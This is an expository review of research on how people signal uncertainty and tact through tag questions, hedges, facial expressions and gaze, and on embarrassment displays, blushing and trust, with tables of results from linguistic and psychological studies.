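A tag question is a short question added to a statement. The linguist Janet Holmes sorted tags by what speakers use them for. In one of her examples, given in Coates's textbook chapter *Gender differences in conversational practice*, a husband asks his wife about a guest, "She's coming around noon isn't she?" He is unsure of the time and wants confirmation. Holmes called such tags modal.

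The other tags concern the listener, and Holmes called them affective. A teacher who says to a pupil "The hen's brown isn't she?" can see the hen and is inviting the pupil to join in, so the tag is facilitative. An older child who tells a younger friend "That was pretty silly wasn't it?" uses the tag to soften a criticism. *Tag questions across Irish English and British English* (Barron, Pandarova and Muderack, 2015) describes a further use, in which the speaker adds a tag for emphasis and does not expect a reply.

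Pitch helps separate these uses. A speaker whose voice rises on "isn't she?" is usually asking, while one whose voice falls usually expects agreement. Holmes found a similar contrast in "you know". A radio interviewee who said it with falling pitch was confident that the listener did know, and added "you've heard it before". A young woman telling a close friend that something "was all very embarrassing you know" ended with rising pitch, which Holmes classed as uncertain. But pitch alone does not always show whether a speaker is uncertain. If the teacher's voice rises after "The hen's brown", the pupil still has no reason to think the teacher doubts it.

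### Are tags and hedges a sign of insecurity?

In the 1970s the linguist Robin Lakoff argued that women use more tag questions and hedges than men because society teaches them not to assert themselves, and that this way of talking helps keep them out of power. Lakoff based the claim on introspection and the speech of acquaintances, and called for others to test it.

As Svendsen (2019) points out in *Lakoff and Women's Language*, Lakoff accepted tags from speakers who lacked a fact that the listener probably had, and tags that kept small talk going. Lakoff objected to tags on the speaker's own opinions, as in "The way prices are rising is horrendous, isn't it?" Here nobody else can supply the missing information, so the speaker seems to be asking for approval.

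Holmes tested the claim in 60,000 words of speech, half from women and half from men. Deborah Cameron and colleagues later applied the same categories to 45,000 words of British conversation and then to nine hours of British broadcasts in which one person was in charge, such as a teacher, a presenter or the doctor on a phone-in. *Gender and tags* (Liberman, 2004) sets out the British figures. The table combines facilitative and softening tags.

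| Material | Speakers | Tags expressing uncertainty | Facilitative or softening tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holmes | Women | 18 | 33 |
| Holmes | Men | 24 | 15 |
| British conversation | Women | 9 | 27 |
| British conversation | Men | 24 | 36 |
| Broadcasts, in charge | Women | 3 | 49 |
| Broadcasts, in charge | Men | 10 | 29 |
| Broadcasts, not in charge | Women | 9 | 0 |
| Broadcasts, not in charge | Men | 16 | 0 |

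Women used more tags overall in Holmes's material and men used more in the British conversations, but in all three sets men used more tags that express uncertainty than women did. In the broadcasts, role made a bigger difference than gender. The people in charge used all 78 facilitative and softening tags, while patients, pupils and audience members used tags only to check things. Speakers can therefore use tags to run a conversation, since a tag obliges the other person to answer.

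Holmes found a similar pattern for "you know". Women used it 89 times and men 87 times, but it expressed confidence in 56 of the women's uses and 37 of the men's.

These counts rule out the idea that a tag or a "you know" simply shows insecurity, but they don't quite test what Lakoff objected to. Svendsen notes that Holmes counted tags from speakers who didn't know a fact together with tags from speakers who wanted support for an opinion, so the totals don't show who used more tags to seek support.

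Other studies give conflicting overall numbers. Coates reports that Dubois and Crouch recorded 33 tags in discussions at an academic conference, all by men. Preisler recorded groups of four in Lancaster debating topics such as corporal punishment, and found that women used significantly more hedges than men, and more tags in combination with certain other forms.

*Women Are More Likely Than Men to Use Tentative Language, Aren't They?* (Leaper and Robnett, 2011) pooled 29 studies with 3,502 participants. It counted hedges, tag questions, other expressions of uncertainty and intensifiers such as "so" as tentative language. Women used slightly more of it, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations. If both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman would speak more tentatively than a randomly chosen man about 56% of the time. Knowing only a speaker's gender therefore barely helps a listener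 interpret a hedge.

Leaper and Robnett attribute the difference to sensitivity to other people rather than to a lack of assertiveness. However, the difference was larger in groups than in pairs, which fits this explanation poorly. They had predicted that sensitivity would make it larger in pairs and that competitiveness would make it larger in groups.

An experiment by Linda Carli, which Svendsen describes, suggests another reason for women to speak tentatively. Women who did so had more influence on men, and men trusted them more than assertive women. But listeners also judged tentative women to be less competent and less knowledgeable.

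### Hedging to be polite

Hedges are hard to read as signs of uncertainty mainly because people also use them to be kind. The standard account is Brown and Levinson's theory of politeness, published in full in 1987. In this theory, face, or public image, involves the wish to be approved of and the wish to act freely. Many ordinary acts threaten one or the other. Criticism threatens the wish for approval, for example, and a request threatens the wish to act freely.

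Brown and Levinson proposed that speakers estimate how threatening an act is by adding up three things: the social distance between the two people, the listener's power over the speaker, and how serious the act is in their culture. As the total rises, speakers move from speaking bluntly to softening what they say, then to hinting, and finally to saying nothing. Hedges are one way of softening. A speaker who tells a colleague "I think there might be a small mistake here" leaves the colleague room to disagree, even if the mistake is obvious.

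Youmans found in 2001 that American speakers used 39% of their probability words, such as "maybe" and "could", to save face rather than to express likelihood. Speakers also hedge in this way when they plainly know better. In *When to generate hedges in peer-tutoring interactions*, Abulimiti, Clavel and Cassell (2023) studied teenagers who taught each other algebra and found hedges in 507 of the tutors' 4,721 turns. Earlier work on such lessons had shown that confident tutors hedged more when they got on less well with their pupils, and that the pupils then attempted and solved more problems. Those hedges helped tutors correct wrong answers without embarrassing the pupils.

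*Encoding and Decoding Hidden Meanings in Face-to-Face Communication*, by Chu, Tobin and colleagues, reports six experiments on how people break bad news gently. In the first, 34 students at the University of Aberdeen each heard 40 short scenarios. In one, a friend who is out of shape wants to join the cross-country running team. A partner, who secretly worked for the experimenters, then asked "Are they likely to accept me onto the team?" A screen had told the student whether to give the bad news directly, give it indirectly without hurting the partner's feelings, or tell a white lie. In a fourth, neutral condition, the question called for a plain fact about the team. The table shows the share of replies that contained each cue at least once.

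| Cue | Direct | Indirect | White lie | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty term ("maybe", "might", "I guess") | 8% | 46% | 5% | 23% |
| Discourse marker ("well", "you know", "I think") | 8% | 37% | 8% | 17% |
| Head tilt | 12% | 31% | 8% | 13% |
| Filler | 19% | 36% | 10% | 32% |

Uncertainty terms, discourse markers and head tilts were most common in indirect replies. Fillers were about equally common in indirect and neutral replies, perhaps because both took more planning. White lies were the shortest replies and had the fewest of all four cues, so the false replies sounded the most certain in this setting.

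The students had been told to be tactful, and Chu and colleagues had to discard 144 of the 340 indirect replies, mostly because the student had not given the kind of reply requested or had not replied at all. The second experiment avoided some of these problems by giving 32 other students scripted replies of matched length and difficulty. Head tilts and discourse markers again distinguished indirect replies. Uncertainty terms were rare because the students were following a script. They were more frequent in indirect replies than in neutral ones, but the difference narrowly missed significance.

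In the other four experiments, new participants tried to identify the type of reply from recordings. When they watched silent video and chose from four options, they recognised indirect replies 37% of the time in the unscripted recordings and 36% in the scripted ones, compared with 25% expected from guessing. They were more likely to call a reply indirect if it was long or if the speaker tilted their head, shrugged with the face, showed an open palm or looked away.

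When participants could hear the replies and had to classify each as either indirect or neutral, they were right a little over 60% of the time for unscripted replies. Those who heard only the audio recognised 49% of the scripted indirect replies, which is no better than guessing. Video helped people slightly in telling the two kinds apart in both sets. Discourse markers and head tilts made people more likely to judge a reply indirect in both sets, while fillers had no reliable effect.

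The scripts help explain these modest scores. The same sentence, "They are a very fit and competitive team of runners", was the indirect reply when Simon asked about his chances and the neutral reply when he asked why the team was doing well. The participants were given only the reply, without Simon's question, which would have made it immediately clear which one was the bad news.

Context separates doubt from tact in the same way. Suppose Simon asks his friend when the trials start, and the friend says "Ten, I think." The friend has no need to soften a start time and is probably unsure, so Simon should check. Simon then asks whether he will get in, and the friend, who has seen him run, says "Probably not this year, I think." This answer is unwelcome, it concerns Simon himself, and the friend has good grounds for it, so the "I think" is mostly tact and Simon would be unwise to take much hope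 from it. The friend may still be a little unsure, since somebody else picks the team.

A useful test of a hedge is whether the speaker would also have hedged good news. In an experiment by Juanchich and Sirota, cited by Chu and colleagues, people who wanted to save face used more uncertainty expressions than people who spoke plainly, but only when the outcome was bad.

Listeners seem to reason in a similar way. Bonnefon and Villejoubert asked people to imagine a doctor telling them they had "possibly" developed a condition such as insomnia or deafness. The more serious people considered deafness, the more often they thought the doctor was being tactful rather than unsure. A patient who takes "possibly" as tact has reason to think the illness is more likely than the word suggests, so two listeners can adjust their estimates in opposite directions after hearing the same hedge.

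## Eyebrows, gaze and smiles in unsure answers

A speaker's face can show doubt even when their words contain no hedge. In the quiz recordings from Tilburg University, two people gave the same one-word answer, "Shakespeare", but only one was sure of it. By the end of the word, the other had pulled a "funny face", the researchers' term for any marked departure from a neutral expression. Smith and Clark had studied only what speakers said and how they sounded, so Swerts and colleagues filmed the first step of the three-step task to see what the face added.

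Twenty adults answered 40 questions each, giving 800 replies. Four people coded the replies without using the feeling-of-knowing ratings. For facial cues, they noted whether the speaker moved an eyebrow from its neutral position, smiled (even silently), looked down, up or to the side, or made a funny face. They marked a cue only when it was clearly present. The table gives the average feeling of knowing, from 1 to 7, for replies with and without each cue.

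| Cue | Answers with it | Answers without it | Non-answers with it | Non-answers without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyebrow movement | 5.74 | 6.46 | 3.61 | 2.85 |
| Looking down | 6.07 | 6.45 | 3.68 | 2.51 |
| Looking up | 5.94 | 6.47 | 3.92 | 2.41 |
| Looking to the side | 5.98 | 6.64 | 3.11 | 2.71 |
| Smile | 6.07 | 6.35 | 3.52 | 2.86 |
| Funny face | 5.17 | 6.37 | 3.17 | 3.02 |

Two tables in the 2003 paper have these column headings swapped, so they appear to show that people gave more signs of doubt the surer they felt. The paper's text contradicts this, and *Signaling and detecting uncertainty in audiovisual speech by children and adults* (Krahmer and Swerts, 2004) prints the same data with the headings corrected.

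All six cues were associated with a weaker feeling of knowing for answers and a stronger one for non-answers, though for non-answers only the differences for looking up and looking down were reliable. In the 2003 data, the number of cues in a reply, including fillers, delays and high final pitch, correlated with feeling of knowing at −0.42 for answers and +0.46 for non-answers. The number of cues therefore accounts for about 18% of the variation in how sure people felt about their answers.

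The averages also show that a single cue is weak evidence of uncertainty. Answers given with an upward look still averaged 5.94 out of 7, so most people who looked up before answering were fairly sure of their answers. Many of the questions were easy, and speakers gave 61% of them the top rating.

The 2003 analysis treated the 800 replies as if 800 different people had given them, so a few expressive speakers could have shaped the results. In 2005, Krahmer and Swerts compared each speaker with themselves. They left out gaze, but eyebrow movements and funny faces still went with doubt in answers. On the scale from 0 to 1, the averages were 0.83 with an eyebrow movement and 0.92 without, and 0.68 with a funny face and 0.91 without. The funny face was the strongest visual cue, but the comparison covers only ten of the 20 speakers, presumably because the others never made one. Smiles no longer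 made a reliable difference. In non-answers, no visual cue made a reliable difference, but those comparisons rest on only four to twelve speakers. The evidence that cues reverse between answers and non-answers is therefore stronger for fillers and delays than for facial cues.

### Thinking faces and shrugs

Marjorie and Charles Goodwin described the "thinking face" in 1986. A person searching for a word turns away from the listener with a distant look, in a stereotyped expression of hard thought. According to Swerts and colleagues, speakers seem to use it to show that they are searching and to explain why they have stopped talking. Clark and Fox Tree said that "um" has much the same function. Both are mainly signs of searching, and the speaker may be certain of the name once they find it.

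It is hard to say how far speakers make this face for the listener's benefit. The Tilburg speakers could not see the experimenter, so they cannot have looked away only to break eye contact. But they knew the experimenter was watching them on a monitor, so they had an audience. Nobody varied that audience, as Finlayson and Corley did for disfluency. Looking away may simply help people concentrate.

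The funny faces were closer to shrugs. Krahmer and Swerts describe the typical one as widened eyes with mouth movements, such as pulling down the corners of the lips, stretching the lips or pressing them together, and sometimes a movement of the brows. Researchers have described a similar "facial shrug" as a marker of uncertainty. But experiments by Chu and colleagues showed that a facial shrug, like "I think", can also come across as tact.

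These cues may disappear outside the quiz. *Non-verbal cues in eyewitness testimonies do not predict accuracy or credibility assessments* compared witnesses' behaviour with their own ratings of confidence in their statements. Shrugs, smiles, brow movements, shifts of the eyes and closed eyes had no significant relation to confidence. Only a leftover category, "other facial expressiveness", was slightly more likely when witnesses were less confident, and the effect may be too small to matter in practice. That category is the nearest equivalent of the Tilburg funny face, so the two studies at least agree on which kind of expression to look at first. A witness also has far more to plan than someone answering a quiz question, and many facial movements during testimony may be related to telling the story.

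### Why smiles are a poor guide

Among the visual cues in the 2003 table, the smile made the smallest difference to answers, 0.28 of a point on a seven-point scale. In an explanation they call anecdotal, Swerts and colleagues suggest that some people smile because they are delighted to know the answer, and others because they are ashamed of not knowing the answer to a question that seems easy. Coders who record only whether a smile occurred group both kinds together, so the two largely cancel out in the average.

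The children's results in the later Tilburg study fit this explanation. In the 2004 analysis, which pooled all the replies, Krahmer and Swerts found that children's answers with a smile had a slightly higher average feeling of knowing than those without, 0.92 against 0.89, though the difference could be due to chance. In 2005, they compared each child's answers with and without a smile, and the two averages were identical.

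Swerts and colleagues expected that the kind of smile and the accompanying cues would distinguish pleasure from shame. For example, a smile after a long pause with lowered eyes is unlikely to express triumph. They could not test this because most combinations of cues were too rare in their 800 replies. For now, a smile during an answer suggests that the speaker feels something about it, but gives very little indication of whether that feeling is pleasure or shame.

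### Children and older people

The children, 21 pupils aged seven and eight, answered 30 easier questions. When asked who discovered America, one said Columbus, one said pirates and one said Saddam Hussein. They rated their feeling of knowing by choosing one of five drawn faces, from sad to smiling, and their ratings were about as accurate as the adults'. The ratings averaged 0.96 for correct answers, 0.54 for wrong ones and 0.36 for non-answers.

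Krahmer and Swerts conclude that adults show their uncertainty more clearly and consistently than children do, but this is true of only some cues. Children who were unsure of an answer took longer, moved their eyebrows more and pulled more funny faces, much as adults did. The total number of cues correlated with feeling of knowing at −0.39 in children's answers, almost the same as in adults'. Unlike in adults, fillers had no reliable link with doubt in the children. In non-answers, the correlation was strong for adults but only 0.08 for children, so a teacher can learn little from how a child of this age says "I don't know".

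Viewers did find the children harder to judge. Forty adults and 40 children, none of whom had taken part as speakers, watched filmed answers and judged how certain each speaker was. The speakers had felt sure of half of the answers. The table gives the average judgement, from 0 for very uncertain to 1 for very certain.

| Viewers | Speakers | Sure answers | Unsure answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | Adults | 0.79 | 0.32 |
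| Adults | Children | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Children | Adults | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Children | Children | 0.70 | 0.53 |

The children were also worse at reading other people, even adults whose doubt was obvious to adult viewers. Earlier studies had found that four-year-olds can tell certain from uncertain speakers, but those speakers expressed their certainty explicitly. Children seem to take longer to learn to read certainty from faces and voices.

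Krahmer and Swerts suspect that children of this age know when they are unsure but care less than adults about how they come across. Some children searched for an answer for more than 30 seconds without doing anything to account for the silence. Adults hardly ever took more than ten seconds, and when they did take long, they almost always gave some sign of it. One child repeatedly picked her nose during the quiz, and at least two pulled down the corners of their mouths with their fingers. These are only anecdotes, but they support the view that adults produce some of their cues for an audience. If the cues were only by-products of a difficult search, the children's long searches should have produced plenty of them.

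The pattern in older adults looks much like that in younger adults. In *Nonverbal Cues of Meta-Memory Awareness in Older Adults*, Visser, Postma-Nilsenova and colleagues (2014) put 20 questions each to 23 people aged 70 to 95. These speakers also showed more cues when they were less sure of an answer. When they gave no answer, they showed more cues if they felt surer that they knew it. The researchers had reason to expect fewer cues overall, since some earlier studies had found that older people express negative emotions less intensely. A "puzzled face", coded much like the Tilburg funny face, made the largest difference. Feeling of knowing averaged 4.13 out of 7 for answers with a puzzled face and 6.13 for answers without one, although only eight speakers could be compared. Eyebrow movements and smiles made no reliable difference.

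Visser and colleagues also ran 440 of the clips through software that detects individual facial movements. In answers, puckered lips and dimpled cheeks were associated with a weaker feeling of knowing. The human coders had no separate category for either, so a coding scheme limited to eyebrows, smiles and funny faces may miss some mouth movements. However, the software analysis pooled clips from different speakers, so its results may partly reflect differences between people's faces rather than changes within one face.

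### How well viewers can see doubt

To test whether the face gives viewers information that the voice does not, Swerts and colleagues chose 30 answers and 30 non-answers from their 800 replies. Speakers had felt sure about half of each group and unsure about the other half. The researchers played the replies, without the questions, to 120 students. A third saw silent video, a third heard only the sound, and a third had both. For answers, the students judged how certain the speaker seemed. For non-answers, they judged whether the speaker would recognise the right answer in a multiple-choice test. The table gives their average ratings from 1 to 7.

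| What the students had | Strong feeling of knowing | Weak feeling of knowing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 4.43 | 2.90 | 1.53 |
| Sound only | 4.89 | 2.67 | 2.22 |
| Picture and sound | 5.05 | 2.37 | 2.69 |

Students could tell the two groups of replies apart from the picture alone, but did better with sound alone and best with both. *Audiovisual prosody of uncertainty* (Wollermann, Schröder and Schade, 2014) describes the same advantage for picture and sound together in a longer 2005 article by Swerts and Krahmer. Answers were easier to judge than non-answers, with a difference of 2.62 points for answers and 1.68 for non-answers, perhaps because hesitation has the opposite meaning in a non-answer and viewers had to adjust for that.

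Swerts and colleagues point out a weakness in the result for silent video. Viewers can see that a speaker has not started talking, so they may have judged the delay rather than the expression. The researchers planned to repeat the test with the opening pauses cut out. But delay cannot easily explain why the picture helped students who also had the sound. Students who only listened saw a black screen from the moment each clip began, so they would also notice an opening silence. The extra half point or so from adding the picture must come mostly from something else that was visible.

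The size of these differences is also partly due to the researchers choosing clips from the top and bottom of each speaker's range. Many answers in ordinary conversation fall in between, and viewers would do worse with those.

### Which eyebrow movements look doubtful

The Tilburg recordings show which movements accompany doubt, but not which of them viewers rely on, because several usually occur together. *Dynamic facial movements shape how confident speakers appear* (Nölle, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used computer-generated faces to separate the movements.

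In each two-second clip, a face answered "yes" or "no" to one of three questions, such as "Would they make a good leader?" A program randomly picked one to four movements from a set of 12 in the upper face and gave them one of five strengths. The movements peaked just as the word began. The researchers left out mouth movements because they would have interfered with the speech, so the experiment could not test the mouth's part in a shrug. Participants rated how confident the speaker seemed on a five-point scale from very doubtful to very confident.

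The 44 participants were 22 white British speakers of English and 22 Chinese speakers of Mandarin who had lived in the United Kingdom for less than three months. Each watched 1,800 clips with faces of their own ethnicity and voices in their own language. This gave Nölle and colleagues enough ratings to model each participant separately and find which movements made a speaker seem more confident or more doubtful to that person. They discarded seven of the 88 individual models because these did not separate confidence from doubt well enough, then counted how many participants showed each effect.

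| Movement | Speaker seemed | British participants | Chinese participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowering the brows | Doubtful | 18 of 21 | 14 of 17 |
| Squinting | Doubtful | 19 of 21 | 14 of 17 |
| Closing the eyes | Confident | 17 of 22 | 18 of 21 |
| Raising the brows | Confident | 5 to 9 of 22 | 12 to 15 of 21 |

There is a range for raised brows because the inner and outer parts of the brow can move separately. The result for closed eyes is the most surprising, since shutting the eyes might be expected to look like searching for an answer. Nölle and colleagues connect this result with earlier evidence that a long blink can signal understanding in conversation.

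The two groups agreed on most movements but gave them different weight. Raised brows made speakers look confident to most of the Chinese participants but to fewer than half of the British. Ten of the 21 Chinese participants thought widened eyes suggested confidence, while five of the British thought they suggested confidence and eight thought they suggested doubt. All the participants were young and probably familiar with university life, so their agreement may not extend to people in general.

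The strength of a movement affected judgements only when the movement was associated with doubt. When a face showed movements that a participant associated with doubt and none associated with confidence, British participants judged the speaker confident rather than doubtful 61% of the time at the weakest setting and 22% at the strongest. For Chinese participants, the share fell from 47% to 21%. A faint frown was not enough to make most British participants doubt a plain "yes". Movements associated with confidence produced confident judgements in 87% to 95% of cases at the weakest setting, and strengthening them changed little. Faces may show degrees of doubt but not of confidence, although a share that starts at 95% also has almost no room to rise.

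These effects were strong enough to predict new judgements. Given two clips, one that a participant had called confident and one they had called doubtful, a model based on that participant's other ratings correctly identified which was which about 83% of the time for British participants and 79% for Chinese participants. Because the speakers were animations, the results show only what viewers infer from a face. People who are really unsure may not make the faces that look most doubtful.

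### Raised brows in doubtful speakers

The findings on eyebrows seem to conflict. At Tilburg, people moved their eyebrows more when they were unsure, but participants in the later experiment tended to see raised brows as a sign of confidence. The conflict arises partly because the Tilburg coders noted any departure from the neutral position, counting a frown and a raised eyebrow as the same cue. Both can accompany doubt, according to *Gestural and Prosodic Development Act as Sister Systems* (Hübscher and Prieto, 2019), a review of research on gesture and speech melody.

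The coding probably doesn't explain everything, because Krahmer and Swerts compare their eyebrow category to the muscle movements that raise the brows. If most of the movements they recorded were upward, unsure speakers do raise their eyebrows, but this doesn't explain why viewers interpreted the same movement differently.

One likely reason is the speech that accompanied the movement. The animated speakers said a plain "yes" or "no", and their brows peaked just as the word began, when a raised brow can look like emphasis. A speaker at Tilburg could raise an eyebrow at any point, including while silently searching for an answer or asking "Isn't that Annie M.G. Schmidt?" With rising pitch and a tentative name, the same movement looks more like a request for confirmation. Nölle and colleagues also argue that context determines what a facial movement means. Their method estimated the average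 effect of each movement across random combinations, so it could have missed a movement that looks doubtful only alongside certain others, such as raised brows above a turned-down mouth.

In sign languages, eyebrow movements are part of the grammar. Linguists had described raised brows as a standard marker of yes-or-no questions in many sign languages, and lowered brows as an option when the signer has doubts. Oomen, Esselink and Roelofsen (2026), in *Polar questions in Dutch Sign Language (NGT)*, used role play to vary what signers expected the answer to be and what evidence they had just seen. Signers did not raise their brows consistently and quite often lowered them, so even in a sign language, neither position has one fixed meaning. The researchers suggest that leaning the head or body forward marks the question, which leaves the eyebrows free for other functions.

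The meaning of a frown also depends on whose turn it is to speak. *Eyebrow movements as signals of communicative problems in human face-to-face interaction* presents evidence that listeners furrow their brows to show that they need more information. Someone who frowns while answering a question may doubt the answer, whereas a frown from the person who asked may mean that the answer was unclear.

Lowered eyebrows are a more reliable sign than raised ones that a speaker will look unsure to others. It is still unclear whether speakers who are actually unsure lower their eyebrows more than they raise them, because neither the Tilburg coders nor Visser's separated the two movements. Recoding the original films with a category for each movement would do much to answer this.

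## Laughter, smiles and blushing as signs of embarrassment

A person answering a quiz question can smile from pleasure or from embarrassment. To tell which, an observer needs some idea of what embarrassment is and what embarrassed people do with their eyes, head and hands.

Erving Goffman gave the classic account of embarrassment in 1956. People in an encounter present themselves as a certain sort of person, such as a competent announcer or a considerate guest, and the others treat them accordingly. If something contradicts this presentation, nobody quite knows how to go on, and the person who gave it becomes flustered. For example, a guest who calls the host by the wrong name no longer seems like an attentive friend, and the host, who has to respond somehow, may be embarrassed too.

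The rival view is that people are embarrassed because they fear that others now think worse of them. This fits people's own reports. *Flustered and Faithful* (Feinberg, Willer and Keltner, 2011) summarises earlier findings that embarrassed people feel scrutinised and sense that they have endangered the identity they want.

Both views explain the guest's embarrassment. Goffman's account more easily explains embarrassment when nobody's good opinion seems to be at stake, as when friends sing "Happy Birthday to You" to someone in a restaurant. The person has no part to play and can only sit there. A defender of the other view can answer that anyone at the centre of attention risks making a bad impression. But people run that risk in nearly every social situation, so this answer makes the theory hard to test.

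In *The beholder beheld*, Semin and Manstead (1981) drew on both ideas to argue that people who disrupt a social rule become aware of a gap between how they see themselves and how they suppose others now see them. A man who walks into a glass door may not think he is clumsy, but he can imagine that he looked clumsy to others. On this account, the audience can be imaginary.

Krishna, Herd and Aydınoğlu (2019), who reviewed research on embarrassed consumers, define embarrassment as an emotion that people can also feel in private. The University of Michigan's *Red-faced at the laptop* describes a study of people buying Viagra, some for impotence and some for better performance. The two groups were equally embarrassed in a shop, but online the people buying it for impotence were much more embarrassed than the others. Nobody was watching them, so the feeling must have come from their view of themselves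 or from an audience they imagined.

### The embarrassment display

Penn State's textbook chapter *Negative Self-Conscious Emotions* describes a 1995 study in which the psychologist Dacher Keltner set out to show that embarrassment has its own display. Keltner used recordings from an earlier study in which people had followed instructions to move particular facial muscles. He compared the 15 seconds after each pose in people who said they had felt embarrassed and people who said they had felt amused.

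The embarrassed people looked down first, after about a second. By about two seconds, they were turning their heads away and trying to control a smile, for example by pressing their lips together. The smile appeared at around three seconds. The whole sequence lasted about six seconds, with the downward gaze lasting longest and the turned head second longest. Embarrassed people also shifted their gaze and touched their faces more often than amused people did.

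Keltner acknowledged that making faces on instruction is an unusual way to become embarrassed. The sensors attached to the participants may also have caused some of the face touching.

Unlike embarrassed people, ashamed people lower the head and eyes straight down and do not smile. The table shows how often observers identified each display as the intended emotion in Keltner's 1995 study of boys taking an IQ test, a 1996 study by Keltner and Buswell, and a 2011 study by Widen, Russell and colleagues.

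| Material | How observers answered | Embarrassment recognised | Shame recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films of African American boys (1995) | From a list | 68% | 82% |
| Films of white boys (1995) | From a list | 53% | 52% |
| Photographs of a woman (1996) | From a list | 51% | 56% |
| Photographs of a man (1996) | From a list | 56% | 47% |
| Posed photographs (2011) | From a list | 48% | 66% |
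| The same photographs (2011) | In their own words | 31% | 32% |

In a 1996 study, observers rarely confused embarrassment with shame. Only 7% labelled photographs of embarrassment as shame, roughly the rate expected from guessing, and about 3% labelled photographs of shame as embarrassment. But the same observers recognised fear and disgust more than 80% of the time, so embarrassment is one of the harder expressions to name. It is even harder to name without a list of emotions to choose from. When Keltner asked observers to describe embarrassed people in their own words, they most often said "sad", followed by "nervous".

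The best figures on how well people tell embarrassment from amusement come from photographs that Feinberg and colleagues prepared for their experiments. They asked 78 people online to choose among nine emotions, including amusement and shame. On average, people chose embarrassment for 68% of the embarrassed women and 77% of the embarrassed men. The lowered gaze and half-hidden smile are therefore usually enough for observers to recognize embarrassment without knowing the situation, but they can fail when observers know something about it, as an experiment on cheating described below shows.

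### Why show it?

According to the appeasement hypothesis, people who break a norm annoy those around them, and looking embarrassed reduces that annoyance by showing that the person knows what they did and still accepts the rule. Keltner, Young and Buswell (1997) group embarrassment with shame as ways of placating others after the event, and contrast them with modesty and shyness, which help to prevent conflict. The display also resembles the head bobbing and bared teeth that some other animals use to show submission.

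If embarrassment helps people in this way, they should want others to notice it. Leary, Landel and Patton tested this in *The Motivated Expression of Embarrassment Following a Self-Presentational Predicament* (1996). People who had just done an embarrassing task expressed more embarrassment when the researcher did not already know how they felt. In a second experiment, people who thought the researcher had not taken their blushing for embarrassment tried to repair their image in other ways, while those who thought she had did not. So at least part of the display is a signal in Clark and Fox Tree's sense, because people show less of it once the other person knows they are embarrassed.

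Looking embarrassed does seem to improve how others judge a person. *Blushing after a moral transgression in a prisoner's dilemma game* (de Jong, Peters and colleagues, 2002) describes a 1982 experiment by Semin and Manstead in which people watched a video of a shopper knocking over a display of toilet rolls in a food shop. Viewers credited him with better personal qualities when he looked embarrassed than when he did not.

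Feinberg and colleagues point out two other explanations for results like this. Observers may prefer anyone who shows some emotion, or anyone whose emotion fits the situation. So the researchers compared embarrassment with pride as well as with a neutral expression, and in two experiments they showed the face without a story.

Their main measure was a trust game. The participant received ten raffle tickets and could send any number to a partner. The experimenter tripled the tickets sent, and the partner decided how many to return, so it made sense to send tickets only to someone likely to share. In one version, 688 students saw photographs of supposed partners. In another, 48 students sat in a room with a partner who secretly worked for the experimenters. The experimenter loudly congratulated this partner on a perfect test score, and the partner reacted with embarrassment or pride. In the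 control condition, the experimenter made no announcement. The table gives the average number of tickets sent.

| Partner | Photographs | In person |
|---|---|---|
| Embarrassed | 6.26 | 8.41 |
| Proud | 5.78 | 6.40 |
| Neutral | 5.75 | 6.56 |

The photographs made a difference of about half a ticket, and the live reaction about two. Students who met the embarrassed partner rated the partner no weaker, and reported no more compassion, than the other students did, which counts against the idea that they gave out of pity. But each condition had only about 16 students, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

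Feinberg and colleagues also tested whether people who embarrass easily deserve the extra trust. They filmed 57 students describing an embarrassing moment, then had each divide ten tickets between themselves and a stranger. Students who looked more embarrassed gave away slightly more, with a correlation of 0.27 after adjusting for how embarrassing the stories were. In a separate group of 38 people, those who expected to feel more embarrassed in 12 imagined situations were also more generous, with a correlation of 0.38. These correlations account for about 7% and 14% of the variation in giving, so embarrassment gives observers some reason to trust a person, but not a strong one in any single case.

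### Can people fake it?

If looking embarrassed earns trust, dishonest people have a reason to look embarrassed. If they succeeded often enough, others would learn to ignore the display. Economists and biologists conclude that a display can keep its value only if it is hard to fake for people who lack the quality it signals. An involuntary sign meets this condition because a person who does not care what others think cannot produce it at will.

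The embarrassed expression is only somewhat hard to fake. It takes several coordinated movements, and people may not have full control over the muscles that hold back a smile. Yet the faces in Feinberg and colleagues' photographs belonged to actors, and the partner who won two extra tickets had practised the reaction. Feinberg and colleagues concede that people can fake the expression at least partly. Their experiments show that observers believe it, but not that it is hard to fake. The expression may survive as a signal because people seldom gain much from faking embarrassment over something like a dropped glass.

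Blushing is a better candidate for a reliable sign of embarrassment than laughter or smiling, since nobody can blush at will. In 1999, de Jong asked people to read about embarrassing incidents in a shop. Readers judged characters who blushed more trustworthy than those who did not, and a blush helped more than other signs of embarrassment.

De Jong and colleagues found the opposite of what they expected when they moved from stories to real encounters. They paired women students who strongly favoured cooperation and had them play ten rounds of a game face to face. In each round, both players raised a sign to cooperate or to cheat. If both cooperated, each earned 1.25 guilders, and if both cheated, each earned 0.50. If only one cheated, she earned 2 guilders and the other got nothing. Both players had heard that cooperating was the moral choice, but the experimenters had secretly told one of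 them to cheat in the fourth round. A sensor on the cheek measured blushing, and the players rated each other after every round.

In the 25 pairs that de Jong and colleagues analysed, the cheats blushed. Their partners' ratings of their reliability fell from 90 to 58 out of 100, and fell further when the partner saw a stronger blush (correlation −0.45). Seven of the 25 partners cheated back in the next round, and the players they cheated had blushed about as much as the other cheats.

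De Jong and colleagues suggest that blushing exposed the cheats. Raising the wrong sign once might have been a joke or an experiment, but blushing over it suggested that the player knew she had done wrong. Alternatively, partners who had already become suspicious may have perceived more blushing, since the same partner rated both the blush and the player's reliability. The sensor's measure of blushing was unrelated to trust and almost unrelated to the blushing that partners saw, with a correlation of only 0.12.

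In *Saved by the blush*, Dijk, Koenig and colleagues (2011) removed this problem by colouring the blush onto a photograph. The 196 participants played two rounds of a similar game online against a virtual opponent, who they knew was not real. She cooperated and then cheated. After she cheated, participants saw her with a neutral or an embarrassed face, with or without a blush, and decided how much of ten dollars to entrust to her. They also rated her from 1 to 7.

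| Face after cheating | Trustworthy | Sincerely sorry |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, no blush | 3.58 | 2.71 |
| Neutral, blush | 4.21 | 4.37 |
| Embarrassed, no blush | 3.09 | 2.25 |
| Embarrassed, blush | 3.44 | 2.35 |

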